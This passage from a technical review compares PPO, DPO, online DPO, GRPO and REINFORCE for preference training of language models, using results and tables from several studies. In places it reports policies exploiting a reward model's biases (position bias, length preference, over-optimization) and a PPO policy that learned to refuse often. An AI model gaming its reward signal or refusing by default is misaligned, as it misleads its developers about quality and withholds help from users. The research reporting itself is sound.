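PPO leads on all five datasets, by between 0.1 and 1.2 points. Ivison and colleagues report that the average lead is statistically significant (p < 0.05 in a two-tailed paired t-test). Running such a test on the five rounded averages gives p ≈ 0.04. This is evidence of a consistent lead across datasets, but it is little help in estimating how much a score would vary between repeated runs. An appendix to their paper lists a PPO run on UltraFeedback with the same set-up that scored 61.7, half a point below the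 score in the table. Using that score would reduce PPO's lead on UltraFeedback from 1.2 to 0.7.

The category averages are less stable than the overall average. PPO's lead in safety comes entirely from Chatbot Arena; on the other four datasets, DPO was ahead by an average of 0.2 points. Most of PPO's lead in reasoning comes from Nectar. Coding was the only category where PPO led on every dataset. It trailed DPO in truthfulness on four of the five.

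The Chatbot Arena result also bears on inherited bias. The model scored 91.8 on safety before preference training, 67.3 after DPO and 79.4 after PPO. Ivison and colleagues suggest that Chatbot Arena's volunteer voters tend to prefer more toxic responses. PPO passed on less of that preference, but it also improved instruction following less, so its policy may simply have moved less from the starting model.

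Ivison and colleagues repeated the comparison on UltraFeedback with Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on the same examples as TÜLU 2. The starting model scored 61.3, DPO reached 64.1, and PPO with a reward model of the same size reached 64.9. They describe this result as "DPO performing better than PPO", but their table shows the opposite. PPO's overall lead was close to the earlier average, but this time it came from instruction following, where PPO was 5.6 points better. DPO was slightly ahead on the average of the other five categories.

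### Dialogue and safety

Xu and colleagues compared the methods on two dialogue and two programming datasets. They also tested iterated DPO, a semi-online form in which each round's trained policy becomes the reference policy for the next. In the dialogue experiments, a reward model labelled the new preference pairs.

On HH-RLHF with Llama 2 7B, a reward model not used in training scored the fine-tuned starting model at 0.532, DPO at 0.611, iterated DPO at 0.678 and PPO at 0.718. Iterated DPO closed more than half of the gap between DPO and PPO.

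Direct comparisons of the responses were closer. On 100 prompts, GPT-4 preferred PPO's response 42 times and DPO's 30 times, with 28 ties. A difference that size could easily arise by chance (a sign test gives p ≈ 0.2). Human judges preferred PPO by 45% to 29%. Against iterated DPO, PPO led 36 to 28 with GPT-4 as the judge and 38% to 33% with human judges.

The other dialogue dataset, SafeRLHF, has separate labels for helpfulness and safety. Xu and colleagues combined them by preferring the more helpful response when both were safe and the safer one otherwise. They then varied the starting model and the preference pairs. The helpfulness scores below are relative to Beaver, a model released with the dataset.

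| Training data and starting model | Helpfulness, DPO | Helpfulness, PPO | Safe responses, DPO | Safe responses, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, standard fine-tuned model | −4.19 | 1.69 | 55.4% | 99.5% |
| All pairs, model also fine-tuned on the dataset's safe responses | −1.62 | 4.47 | 71.8% | 99.6% |
| Pairs with two unsafe responses removed | 2.46 | 5.88 | 80.8% | 92.6% |
| Pairs with two safe responses removed as well | −2.86 | −8.04 | 95.8% | 94.9% |

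With all the pairs, PPO's lead in safety was 44 points from the standard model and 28 from the model that had already seen safe responses. On the most heavily filtered data, DPO was slightly safer and much more helpful. (The two filtered rows may not be fully matched, because PPO appears to have started from the standard model and DPO from the other one.)

The paper's main results mix these conditions. For Llama 2, the DPO figures match the run on the most heavily filtered pairs, and the PPO figures match the run on all pairs. The resulting comparison, 95.8% for DPO against 99.5% for PPO, understates PPO's advantage on the full data and leaves out DPO's advantage on the filtered data.

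Removing the pairs with two safe responses left labels that rewarded only safety. Xu and colleagues explain that refusing to answer is always safe, and that the PPO policy began to refuse often. Its helpfulness fell by 13.9 points, compared with 5.3 for DPO. So PPO doesn't always inherit less of a flaw in the data than DPO does, though it seemed to with Chatbot Arena.

Iterated DPO came close to PPO on safety but not on helpfulness. After four rounds on Llama 2, 99.9% of its responses were safe, and its helpfulness score was −2.96.

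### Programming, and the settings PPO needed

For the programming tasks, Xu and colleagues used ground-truth tests instead of a learned reward model. On APPS, a set of programming problems, PPO received a reward of 10 if a program passed every test case and 0 otherwise. For iterated DPO, the policy wrote five programs per problem, and the same tests determined which were correct. On CodeContests, a harder set, ordinary DPO trained on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset.

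The table gives results for Code Llama 34B. An APPS problem counts as solved if any of five programs passes. For each CodeContests problem, the policy writes 1,000 programs and submits up to ten that pass the public tests.

| Method | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 15.2% |
| DPO | not given | not given | not given | 0.0% |
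| Iterated DPO | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 22.4% |

PPO was the only method that improved on the fine-tuned model. DPO scored zero on CodeContests because training broke down, and after one pass through the data the policy was writing meaningless fragments of code. PPO's advantage over the fine-tuned model depended on model size. With the 7-billion-parameter version of Code Llama, PPO solved 29.4% of the introductory problems, compared with 30.0% for the fine-tuned model and 20.9% for iterated DPO.

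Because the tests are almost always right, this part of the study measures how well each method uses an accurate signal, not how either method responds to the errors of a learned reward model.

PPO's success here depended on three settings. Advantage normalisation rescales the advantage estimates in each batch to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. A larger batch, 512 responses by default instead of 64, makes each update less noisy. A moving-average reference slowly updates the reference policy towards the policy being trained instead of keeping it frozen.

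Without these settings, PPO solved only 18.0% of the introductory problems in APPS, less than half the starting model's score. Advantage normalisation raised that to 38.1%, the larger batch to 42.3% and the moving reference to 44.4%. The settings hardly mattered in dialogue. On HH-RLHF, basic PPO scored 0.706, already above both forms of DPO, and the three settings together added 0.012.

The moving reference also means that PPO's KL penalty no longer measures the distance from the original model, so the policy can move further from it at the same $\beta$. The two methods then no longer share the objective from which DPO was derived.

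### How much the data matters

In the experiments by Ivison and colleagues, changing the dataset affected scores much more than changing the method. Across the five datasets used to compare DPO and PPO, the best and worst scores were 6.3 points apart under each method, and the datasets ranked in the same order. Across 14 datasets tested with DPO alone, scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0.

A small change in the labels can matter as much as the choice of method. UltraFeedback rates each response overall and on several aspects. DPO scored 60.3 when the overall rating determined the chosen response and 61.0 when the average of the aspect ratings did. That difference of 0.7 equals PPO's average lead over DPO.

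The limit of 60,908 pairs may also have affected the result. Ivison and colleagues imposed it to save computation, but they had already trained DPO on larger versions of three of the datasets. DPO scored 57.8 with 500,000 StackExchange pairs, 58.1 with 158,530 HH-RLHF pairs and 59.2 with 180,099 Nectar pairs. All three scores are higher than PPO's on the smaller versions. PPO might have improved with more pairs too, but a developer who lacks the compute to run PPO on a large dataset may do just as well by running DPO on all of it.

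In the study by Xu and colleagues, the choice of data mattered about as much as the choice of method on HH-RLHF. When they trained on only one subset of the dataset, PPO's score fell from 0.718 to 0.602 and DPO's from 0.615 to 0.544. PPO's drop of 0.116 was slightly larger than its 0.103 lead over DPO on the full dataset, and that lead shrank by almost half, to 0.058.

The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) contrasts an 8% improvement from better data with a 2.5% improvement from PPO. Those figures are the largest gains in different categories: instruction following and truthfulness for data, mathematics for PPO. The averages are a better guide. On average, the best and worst of the five datasets differed by 6.3 points, and the two methods differed by 0.7. The survey also credits Ivison and colleagues with showing that DPO can match PPO when the preference data is good. In their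 table, though, PPO led by 1.2 points on UltraFeedback, the best of the five datasets.

### Other differences between the two methods' runs

PPO and DPO train differently even when they start from the same preference pairs. In the main runs by Ivison and colleagues, PPO trained on one newly generated response per prompt, while DPO made three passes over the stored pairs. On UltraFeedback, PPO took three days, plus about ten hours to train its reward model, and DPO took nine hours.

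Generating responses took more than 95% of PPO's training time. A faster version generated responses for 512 prompts at a time instead of 64, so the policy learned from some responses that a slightly earlier version of it had written. Training time fell from 60 hours to 12, and the average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1. DPO scored 61.0 on the same data, so PPO's lead shrank from 0.7 points to 0.1.

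Ivison and colleagues tuned the two methods more evenly than Xu and colleagues did, searching over several settings for both in pilot runs. Xu and colleagues tried several batch sizes for DPO and a few values of $\beta$ for both methods, but they trained PPO for more passes than DPO (five versus two on dialogue, and 16 versus one on code). They also kept the PPO checkpoint that did best on validation data, a step they do not describe for DPO.

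Neither group compared the methods at equal KL divergence, and PPO's lead on HH-RLHF shrank sharply when the KL penalty was stronger. At $\beta = 0.1$, PPO scored 0.718 and DPO 0.611, but at $\beta = 0.2$ the scores were 0.629 and 0.597. Part of the measured gap may therefore reflect how far each policy was allowed to move from the reference model.

Results from PPO may also be harder to reproduce. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) compares the weight changes from training Llama 3.1 8B with three random seeds. For models trained to be more helpful, the changes had an average cosine similarity of 0.998 under DPO and 0.925 under PPO, where 1 means the same direction. For models trained to be less helpful, the figures were 0.999 and 0.874. Different weights can still produce similar benchmark scores, but these results are a reason for caution about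 a lead of 0.7 points.

### Repeats on newer models

The lead did not hold up when a group overlapping with Ivison and colleagues repeated the comparison. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a later family of models built on Llama 3.1, includes two tests in which DPO and PPO learned from the same labels. In one, neither method improved an early checkpoint when trained on UltraFeedback. The checkpoint scored 55.7 before this training, 55.2 after DPO, and 54.5 or 55.5 after PPO, depending on $\beta$.

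Length-normalised DPO, which adjusts the log-probabilities for response length, did better, scoring 57.3, but it scored as low as 46.8 with other settings. That difference of more than ten points is far larger than any between ordinary DPO and PPO in this test.

For the other test, the group trained a reward model on a mix of preference data from later in the project and used the same prompts for both methods. PPO's average score was slightly lower than DPO's. PPO took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took about four hours on one. The group had not tuned the reward model and thought more tuning or computation might improve PPO. It chose DPO for most of its preference training because DPO needed less computation.

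A comparison on a larger model favoured PPO. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, trained Llama 3.1 70B Instruct with PPO, REINFORCE and three versions of DPO. REINFORCE is a simpler online method that compares each response's reward with the average for other responses to the same prompt, instead of using a value function. Arena Hard and AlpacaEval 2 use an AI judge to compare responses, and the AlpacaEval score here corrects for length.

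| Method | Arena Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | Average response length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.7 | 38.1 | 1,729 |
| DPO, three versions | 52.6–52.9 | 40.4–41.1 | 1,497–1,515 |
| PPO | 58.6 | 43.8 | 1,843 |
| REINFORCE | 85.0 | 57.6 | 2,200 |

PPO beat the best version of DPO by 5.7 points on Arena Hard and 2.7 on AlpacaEval 2. The methods did not use exactly the same labels, because DPO learned only from the preference pairs, while the reward model behind PPO and REINFORCE had also learned from separate ratings of the responses. REINFORCE's lead over PPO was much larger than PPO's lead over DPO, so the PPO result does not represent online training in general. DPO also made responses shorter than the starting model's, while PPO made them longer.

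Other reports lean toward DPO or find no advantage for PPO. *HelpSteer2* (2024), an earlier paper on the ratings behind that reward model, compared DPO, iterated DPO and PPO on Llama 3 70B and found that a DPO model did especially well on Arena Hard and on a test of truthfulness. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), on a Polish language model, found that PPO with a reward model the developers had trained for Polish did no better than DPO.

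*TaP* (2025) applied PPO and DPO to five families of open models, but the two methods did not share labels. It split each preference dataset in two, fitted the reward model to one half and trained DPO on the other. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) trained only with REINFORCE, citing REINFORCE's large lead over PPO and DPO in the 2024 comparison.

Results from one model size may not carry over to another. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compares 20 variants of DPO under the same conditions, along with versions of GRPO, an online method related to PPO that has no value function. The methods ranked differently at 3 billion parameters than at 7 billion. At 1.5 billion parameters, one version of GRPO beat DPO by 8.9 percentage points.

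## Does PPO still win when one reward model scores for every method?

In most of the comparisons so far, PPO learned from a reward model while DPO learned directly from the labels used to train that model. When the same reward model scores outputs for both methods, PPO's advantage largely disappears. Three studies from 2024 and 2025 come close to this design. Only one includes PPO, and in it online DPO beat PPO on every task. The other two replace PPO with simpler online methods that have no value function. In one, GRPO performed about as well as online DPO. In the other, a form of REINFORCE beat offline DPO at 8 billion parameters but not at 70 billion.

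### PPO and DPO on four artificial tasks

*D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) used tasks in which an exact formula gives the true reward. The policies were small open language models from the OPT family, with 1.3 billion parameters for the maths task and 125 million for the others.

For each task, they trained a reward model on 50,000 preference pairs labelled with the true reward, then froze it. PPO used its scores as rewards. Online DPO sampled two responses per prompt from the current policy, used the reward model to choose the preferred one and applied the DPO loss. Offline DPO trained directly on the 50,000 pairs. PPO and online DPO thus shared a reward model, while offline DPO shared only the original labels with them. The online DPO code was adapted from the PPO trainer, so the two online methods were otherwise similar. In companion runs with fewer labelled pairs, these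 two methods also had the same sampling budget, counted in the paper as 64,000 machine-labelled preferences.

The table gives the true reward at the end of training.

| Task | What the true reward measures | Offline DPO | PPO | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique Nouns | Different nouns in a 50-token response | 12 | 24.9 | 33.2 |
| Word Collector | How many of 30 listed words a short response contains | 6.9 | 6.7 | 7.8 |
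| Contrastive Distillation | Log-probability under a larger model minus that under a smaller one | 0.08 | −0.20 | 0.22 |
| Math Expressions | Minus the edit distance from the correct working | −17.1 | −13.2 | −3.5 |

With the DPO loss, fresh samples worked better than the stored pairs on all four tasks. PPO also used fresh samples, but it did worse than offline DPO on Word Collector and Contrastive Distillation. The difference on Word Collector is only 0.2 words, and the paper gives no error estimates for these runs.

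Singhal and colleagues say little about why PPO did worse. They found the DPO loss generally more stable and used it for the rest of their experiments. In an appendix, they report that the KL coefficient and batch size mattered most for stable convergence. They used a batch size of 64, and a larger one had helped PPO in Xu and colleagues' programming tests, so more tuning may have improved PPO here too.

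The fixed reward model also became less reliable as training went on. On pairs sampled during online DPO, its agreement with the true reward generally fell, at some points to nearly the 50% expected from guessing. A low final true reward could therefore mean that PPO failed to raise the reward model's score, or that it raised the score by exploiting the model's errors. These explanations have opposite implications for inherited bias, and we can't tell from the true rewards alone which one is correct.

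The full D2PO method deals with the decline by retraining the reward model on new gold labels as the policy changes. According to the paper, labels from this updated model were also more useful with the DPO loss than with PPO.

These tasks show how well each method optimizes a narrow target, which is quite different from writing a good answer. High-scoring responses in Unique Nouns, for example, are little more than strings of nouns.

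### Changing how often the generator is updated

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested more realistic tasks with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On each task, they used the same scorer for every method and varied how recent the training responses were.

Their system holds two copies of the policy. One generates responses while the other trains on them, and the system copies the new weights to the generator every $s$ updates, where $s$ is the synchronisation interval. With $s = 1$, every response comes from the latest policy, so training is fully online. With $s = \infty$, the generator keeps its starting weights, so training is offline. The semi-online runs used intervals of 5, 10 or 100. A longer interval is more efficient because the system can generate many responses in parallel without waiting for the next update.

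They compared DPO at these intervals with GRPO, which samples a group of $N$ responses to each prompt and gives every token in a response the same advantage,

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r_j$$

A response that scores above its group's average becomes more likely, and one that scores below it becomes less likely.

The GRPO runs made only one update on each batch. At that update, the current policy is the same one that generated the responses, so the probability ratio $\rho_t$ is 1 and PPO's clip has no effect. GRPO also has no value function, so these runs are close to the REINFORCE method from *HelpSteer2-Preference*, except that GRPO's group average includes the response being scored. This only multiplies the advantage by $(N-1)/N$, or 7/8 for a group of eight. A tie between GRPO and online DPO is therefore weak evidence about full PPO.

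### Results with a learned reward

For instruction following, Lanchantin and colleagues trained on 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations between users and ChatGPT. Athene-RM-8B, an existing reward model, scored the responses. GRPO used the raw scores, while DPO paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. They trained for 1,500 updates on batches of 32 prompts, or about 48 passes over the full set.

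| Training | AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4 | Arena-Hard, judged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 5$ | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Online DPO beat offline DPO by 29.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 12.2 on Arena-Hard. The DPO runs had the same scorer, learning rate, KL coefficient and fixed reference policy, so the synchronisation interval is the most likely cause. DPO with an interval of 10 achieved nearly all of the gain on AlpacaEval 2 but less than half of it on Arena-Hard. Training was too unstable to use at an interval of 100, which is long for this dataset because a full pass over the prompts takes only about 32 updates.

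The choice between online DPO and GRPO mattered less, and neither won consistently. Online DPO led by 7.9 points on AlpacaEval 2, and GRPO led by 3.9 on Arena-Hard. With the judges swapped, online DPO led on both, by 5.1 and 3.7 points. GRPO got no clear benefit from using the size of the reward scores. The two methods also had different KL coefficients (0.01 for online DPO and 0.001 for GRPO), and the same coefficient can have a different effect under each loss.

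Athene-RM-8B gives higher scores to long answers, and responses grew longer in the online and semi-online runs. To limit the effect on their results, Lanchantin and colleagues chose checkpoints by a reward adjusted for length. Training against this reward model with online DPO on WildChat alone also cut accuracy on Math500, a set of mathematics problems, from 47.4% to 35.0%.

### Results with a verifier

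For mathematics, responses were scored by Math-Verify, a program that checks the final answer against a reference. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. Each DPO pair combined a random correct response with a random wrong one, and problems where the responses were all correct or all wrong were skipped. Those problems gave GRPO no training signal either, because every advantage was zero.

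| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 33.9% | 23.7% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 28.8% |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 100$ | 58.9% | 39.3% | 35.1% |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 39.6% | 32.9% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 33.6% |

Online DPO and GRPO were within a point of each other on all three tests, and generating responses from a policy up to 100 updates old did not visibly hurt performance. The standard errors are about 1 to 1.5 points on Math500, half a point on NuminaMath and 5 points on AMC23. They come from sampling 50 answers per problem and don't include variation between training runs.

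The number of responses in a GRPO group made more difference than the choice between GRPO and online DPO. GRPO scored 55.7% on Math500 with four responses per problem, 58.1% with eight and 57.6% with twelve.

The lead over offline DPO is harder to interpret here than in instruction following, because the online and semi-online DPO runs updated the reference policy along with the generator, while the offline run kept it fixed. Without these updates, online DPO was prone to collapse into very short responses, and its reward fell. The five-point gain on Math500 may therefore depend on the moving reference as well as on fresher samples.

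Lanchantin and colleagues ran two further experiments to test whether the loss had an effect. In the first, they paired every correct response in a group with every wrong one, whereas DPO normally uses one pair per group. In the second, they added the GRPO loss to this version of DPO. Neither change substantially affected the reward on validation problems.

DPO training often diverged suddenly. The researchers reduced the problem by raising epsilon, a constant in the Adam optimiser that limits the size of updates when gradients are tiny. So the instability that Singhal and colleagues found with PPO is not unique to PPO.

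### One reward model as labeller, scorer and judge

The comparison that best separates the loss from the source of the samples comes from Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*. They define a family of losses that makes the policy's implicit rewards match the scores of a reward model $r$. For two responses, the loss is

$$\mathbb{D}\big[\,\beta\,(h_\theta(y_1) - h_\theta(y_2)) \,\big\|\, \eta\,(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))\,\big]$$

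As in the DPO derivation, $h_\theta$ is the log-ratio to the reference policy. $\eta$ sets the scale of the rewards, and $\mathbb{D}$ measures how far apart the two differences are. We call the first difference $a$ and the second $b$.

One choice of $\mathbb{D}$ turns each difference into a probability of winning, $p = \sigma(a)$ and $q = \sigma(b)$, and takes the KL divergence between them:

$$q\log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

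The loss is lowest when $a$ equals $b$. As $b$ goes to infinity, $q$ goes to 1 and the loss becomes $-\log p$, which is the DPO loss. DPO therefore treats every preference as if the gap in reward were infinite, and its loss keeps falling however large $a$ becomes. The version for more than two responses, called the "softmax loss" below, replaces the logistic function with a softmax.

Another choice is a squared distance that compares each response with the average of the others. On fresh samples, this loss gives the same update as RLOO, the leave-one-out form of REINFORCE. Sun and colleagues could therefore run both losses offline and online. They left out PPO because it assigns credit to individual tokens, while their framework scores whole responses.

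The starting policies were 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 models that the researchers had fine-tuned themselves. The reward model was Nemotron-4-340B-RM, and the 120,000 training prompts came from LMSYS-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. For offline DPO, the researchers sampled several responses to each prompt from the starting policy, then marked the highest-scoring one as chosen and a random other one as rejected.

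The same reward model also scored the results. The table shows how often it scored the trained policy's response higher than the starting policy's, on new LMSYS prompts and on AlpacaEval prompts.

| Training | 8B, LMSYS | 8B, AlpacaEval | 70B, LMSYS | 70B, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 70.5% | 71.6% | 81.7% | 82.2% |
| Squared loss, offline | 60.1% | 63.8% | 76.1% | 73.4% |
| Squared loss, online (RLOO) | 77.9% | 74.8% | 78.5% | 76.1% |
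| Softmax loss, offline | 70.2% | 72.3% | 77.1% | 81.0% |
| Softmax loss, online | 78.6% | 77.9% | 85.7% | 85.5% |

On LMSYS prompts, RLOO beat offline DPO by 7.4 points with the 8B policy but lost by 3.2 with the 70B policy. The offline run with the squared loss helps explain the reversal. At 8B, switching from the DPO loss to the squared loss lowered performance by 10.4 points, and switching to fresh samples then raised it by 17.8. At 70B, the change of loss lowered performance by 5.6 points, and fresh samples raised it by only 2.4. The same reversal appears on AlpacaEval prompts. The 70B results come from one run per method, so the smaller differences there are uncertain.

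Online training raised the win rate with both losses, at both sizes and on both sets of prompts. The choice of loss also mattered. The online softmax loss beat RLOO in every column, by up to 9.4 points at 70B.

Sun and colleagues link the softmax loss's advantage to stability. RLOO multiplies a response's gradient by the gap between its reward and the others' average, so a large gap produces a large update. The softmax loss uses the difference between two probabilities, which is at most 1 in size. Several RLOO runs crashed partway through training, while all the softmax runs stayed stable. In the runs they plotted, the softmax loss also raised the reward faster with less growth in KL divergence.

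The online and offline runs had different training budgets. At 70B, online training stopped after at most 250 updates of 64 prompts each, or 16,000 prompts and 64,000 responses. Offline training made a full pass over the 120,000 prompts. The researchers tuned the KL coefficient for each method and kept the checkpoint with the highest reward on validation prompts.

Because the same reward model scores responses for training and evaluates the results, the experiment cleanly measures how well each method optimizes the reward, but it is a poor test of response quality. If the reward model overrates some feature of a response, a policy that learns to produce more of it will win more often, so the win rates include any gains from this bias.

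### Refreshing the pairs or replacing the scorer

Offline DPO improved when Sun and colleagues repeated it. In each round, they sampled new responses from the latest policy, labelled them with the same reward model and made that policy the new reference. The 8B policy's win rate on LMSYS prompts rose from 68.0% after one round to 76.1% after two and 83.0% after three. This is higher than the 77.9% that RLOO reached in a single round, although the later DPO rounds also used new prompts.

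Repeating the training for three rounds also closed the gap between offline and online training with the softmax loss. At 70B, the offline policy scored 75.9%, 85.2% and 90.3% in successive rounds, while the online policy scored 85.7%, 88.3% and 90.1%. Xu and colleagues' iterated DPO had likewise narrowed PPO's lead in dialogue.

The online methods lost their advantage when they could no longer train against the original scorer. In another experiment, Sun and colleagues fitted a new reward model to the offline preference pairs and used it for online training, while keeping Nemotron-4-340B-RM as the judge. On LMSYS prompts, the win rates for both online losses fell to about 57% at 8B and 53% at 70B, compared with 70.5% and 81.7% for offline DPO trained on the original labels. The online methods over-optimized the new reward model, whose scores kept rising during training while the judge's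 scores fell.

That experiment uses a shared gold labeller instead of a shared scorer, and this change in design was enough to reverse the result. The reversal also complicates the explanation for PPO's lead in the shared-labels studies, where PPO won with only a fitted reward model. Sun and colleagues suggest that training a reward model on the available pairs may not be enough, and that offline methods can be competitive when no better reward model is available.

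### Comparisons with different scorers

Several similar studies don't give DPO and PPO the same scorer. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues trained DPO on human preferences and used a reward model only for PPO and REINFORCE. In the earlier *HelpSteer2*, DPO first learned from human ratings, and the reward model labelled pairs only for a later round. The Tülu 3 comparison also used the same labels for both methods, but not the same scorer.

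The results from Wang and colleagues are still useful for comparing PPO with REINFORCE, since those methods did share a reward model and prompts. REINFORCE won by a wide margin even though PPO was trained for two rounds, the second starting from the best checkpoint of the first. REINFORCE also raised the reward model's score much more. The researchers suspect that PPO did worse because of its value function, whose estimates can be biased and unstable. REINFORCE used no value function and sampled four responses per prompt.

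Singhal et al. and Wang et al. both compared PPO with another online method using the same reward model, and PPO lost both times.

Zhang and colleagues have not yet compared DDO-RM, their 2026 method, with PPO under the same reward model, though they call for that test. They compared it with DPO on a 410-million-parameter model, measuring how often the trained policy ranked the preferred response higher in held-out pairs. DDO-RM scored 56.0% and DPO 52.4%, while guessing would score 50%. They also recommend testing DDO-RM with noisy and rescaled rewards, because it relies on the size of the reward scores and may amplify errors in them.

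### Which differences came from the loss and which from the samples

None of these studies compares the methods at equal KL divergence, so some of the margins below may reflect how far each policy moved from its starting point. For PPO, "loss" includes the value function and the rest of the algorithm.

| Study | Result | Margin | What the difference followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singhal and colleagues | Online DPO beat PPO | 8.3 nouns; 1.1 words; 0.42 in log-probability; 9.7 in edit distance | Loss |
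| Singhal and colleagues | Online DPO beat offline DPO | 21.2 nouns; 0.9 words; 0.14 in log-probability; 13.6 in edit distance | Source of samples, though the labeller changed too |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, instruction following | Online DPO beat offline DPO | 29.9 points on AlpacaEval 2; 12.2 on Arena-Hard | Source of samples |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, instruction following | Online DPO and GRPO each won one test | DPO by 7.9 points on AlpacaEval 2; GRPO by 3.9 on Arena-Hard | Loss, with no consistent winner |
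| Lanchantin and colleagues, mathematics | Online DPO beat offline DPO | 3.2 to 5.0 points | Source of samples, possibly helped by a moving reference |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, mathematics | Online DPO and GRPO were level | Less than 1 point | Neither |
| Sun and colleagues, 8B | RLOO beat offline DPO | 7.4 points on LMSYS; 3.2 on AlpacaEval | Source of samples, which outweighed a worse loss |
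| Sun and colleagues, 70B | Offline DPO beat RLOO | 3.2 points on LMSYS; 6.1 on AlpacaEval | Loss, which outweighed fresher samples |
| Wang and colleagues | REINFORCE beat PPO | 26.4 points on Arena Hard; 13.8 on AlpacaEval 2 | Loss |

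## How much of the gap comes from training on the model's own samples?

PPO trains on responses freshly sampled from the current policy, while offline DPO trains on stored ones. The two methods also differ in their loss and usually in their scorer, so comparing them directly can't show how much the samples matter. Tang and colleagues isolated the effect of the samples by running the same loss on stored and fresh responses. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, varied how old the samples were. Fresh samples helped in both studies, though not on every task. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, attribute much of the benefit to the model that labels the samples.

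### One loss on stored and fresh responses

Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind used only T5 models and four public preference datasets: OpenAI's summarization data, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, and Chatbot Arena. They followed the shared-gold-labeller design described earlier. An 11-billion-parameter gold model, trained on the original preference labels, relabelled the pairs for the offline arm. A 770-million-parameter proxy, fitted to the relabelled pairs, guided the online arm.

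The policy also had 770 million parameters. Tang and colleagues first fine-tuned it on both responses from every pair in the four datasets, then used the result as the starting policy and the reference policy. At every step of online training, the policy generated two responses to each of 32 prompts, and the proxy picked the better response in each pair.

They ran no PPO. Both arms used the IPO loss, a relative of DPO's:

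$$\big(\beta\,[h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)] - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)^2$$

As before, $h_\theta$ is the log-ratio of the policy to the reference policy. DPO's loss keeps falling as the difference in $h_\theta$ between the chosen and rejected responses grows, but IPO's loss reaches zero when the difference is $1/(2\beta)$ and then rises again. With $\beta = 0.1$, the target difference is 5, at which point training has multiplied the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's by about 148.

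The proxy compares two responses directly instead of scoring each one. Tang and colleagues randomized the order of the responses during its training, but it still tended to favour one position, and the online policy easily exploited this bias. They fixed this by having the proxy judge each pair in both orders and keeping only the sign of the difference. Neither arm learned from the size of a score, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of PPO's numerical rewards.

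### Quality at equal KL divergence

The gold model judged each trained policy on 2,048 prompts against a strong fixed opponent, a policy trained online with the gold model as labeller. In both arms, the win rate rose with KL divergence and then fell, the usual pattern of over-optimization. At the same KL divergence, the online arm generally had the higher win rate. Its best win rate was also higher on all four datasets, by a wider margin on summarization and helpfulness than on the other two.

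The design favoured the offline arm in two ways, which makes the online lead more convincing. Offline training used the gold model's labels, while online training used a smaller model's approximation of them. The offline results also pooled a sweep over three learning rates, three values of $\beta$ and two lengths of training (4,000 and 20,000 steps), while the online arm used a single configuration and 4,000 steps. Pooling gave the offline arm more chances to reach a high win rate at any given KL divergence. However, the online configuration drew on earlier work that had tuned it extensively for the summarization task.

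### The same data in a different order

Fresh samples might help simply because they are more varied. The online policy generates 128,000 pairs of responses over 4,000 steps and changes during training, so its responses may span a wider range than those in a fixed dataset. To test this explanation, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from the online run, with the proxy's labels, and trained the offline arm on them.

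Replaying the pairs in their original order should reproduce the online run, because the starting policy, the loss and the data are the same. Tang and colleagues confirmed that it did, but only after they matched the data token by token. Losing one or two batches made the learning curves diverge. They then shuffled the pairs, so the offline arm saw the same prompts, responses and labels in random order.

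The shuffled data improved little on the ordinary offline pairs and still fell clearly short of online training. The likely exception was Chatbot Arena, where the shuffled data came much closer. Light shuffling did no harm on the tasks tested, but heavier shuffling lowered the win rate at a given KL divergence. The responses therefore need to come from a recent policy, but not necessarily the current one. The result also depends on the loss, because shuffling did little harm when the policy just learned to imitate the better response in each pair.

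Swamy and colleagues argue that fresh samples add no information about human preferences when a fitted reward model labels them. In this experiment, training on the shuffled data produced a worse policy than the online run, even though both used exactly the same information. On-policy sampling can therefore help even if their argument is correct, because the result of a finite training run also depends on when the policy sees each example.

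The comparison between shuffled data and the ordinary offline pairs is less controlled, because the proxy labeled the shuffled pairs while the gold model labeled the ordinary ones. The proxy's poorer labels may have hidden some of the benefit of wider coverage.

### Better responses and closer responses

To test whether the stored responses were not good enough, Tang and colleagues had the final online policy, which had a very high win rate, write new pairs for the same prompts, then relabelled them with the gold model. Offline training on these pairs for 20,000 steps improved only slightly on the starting policy.

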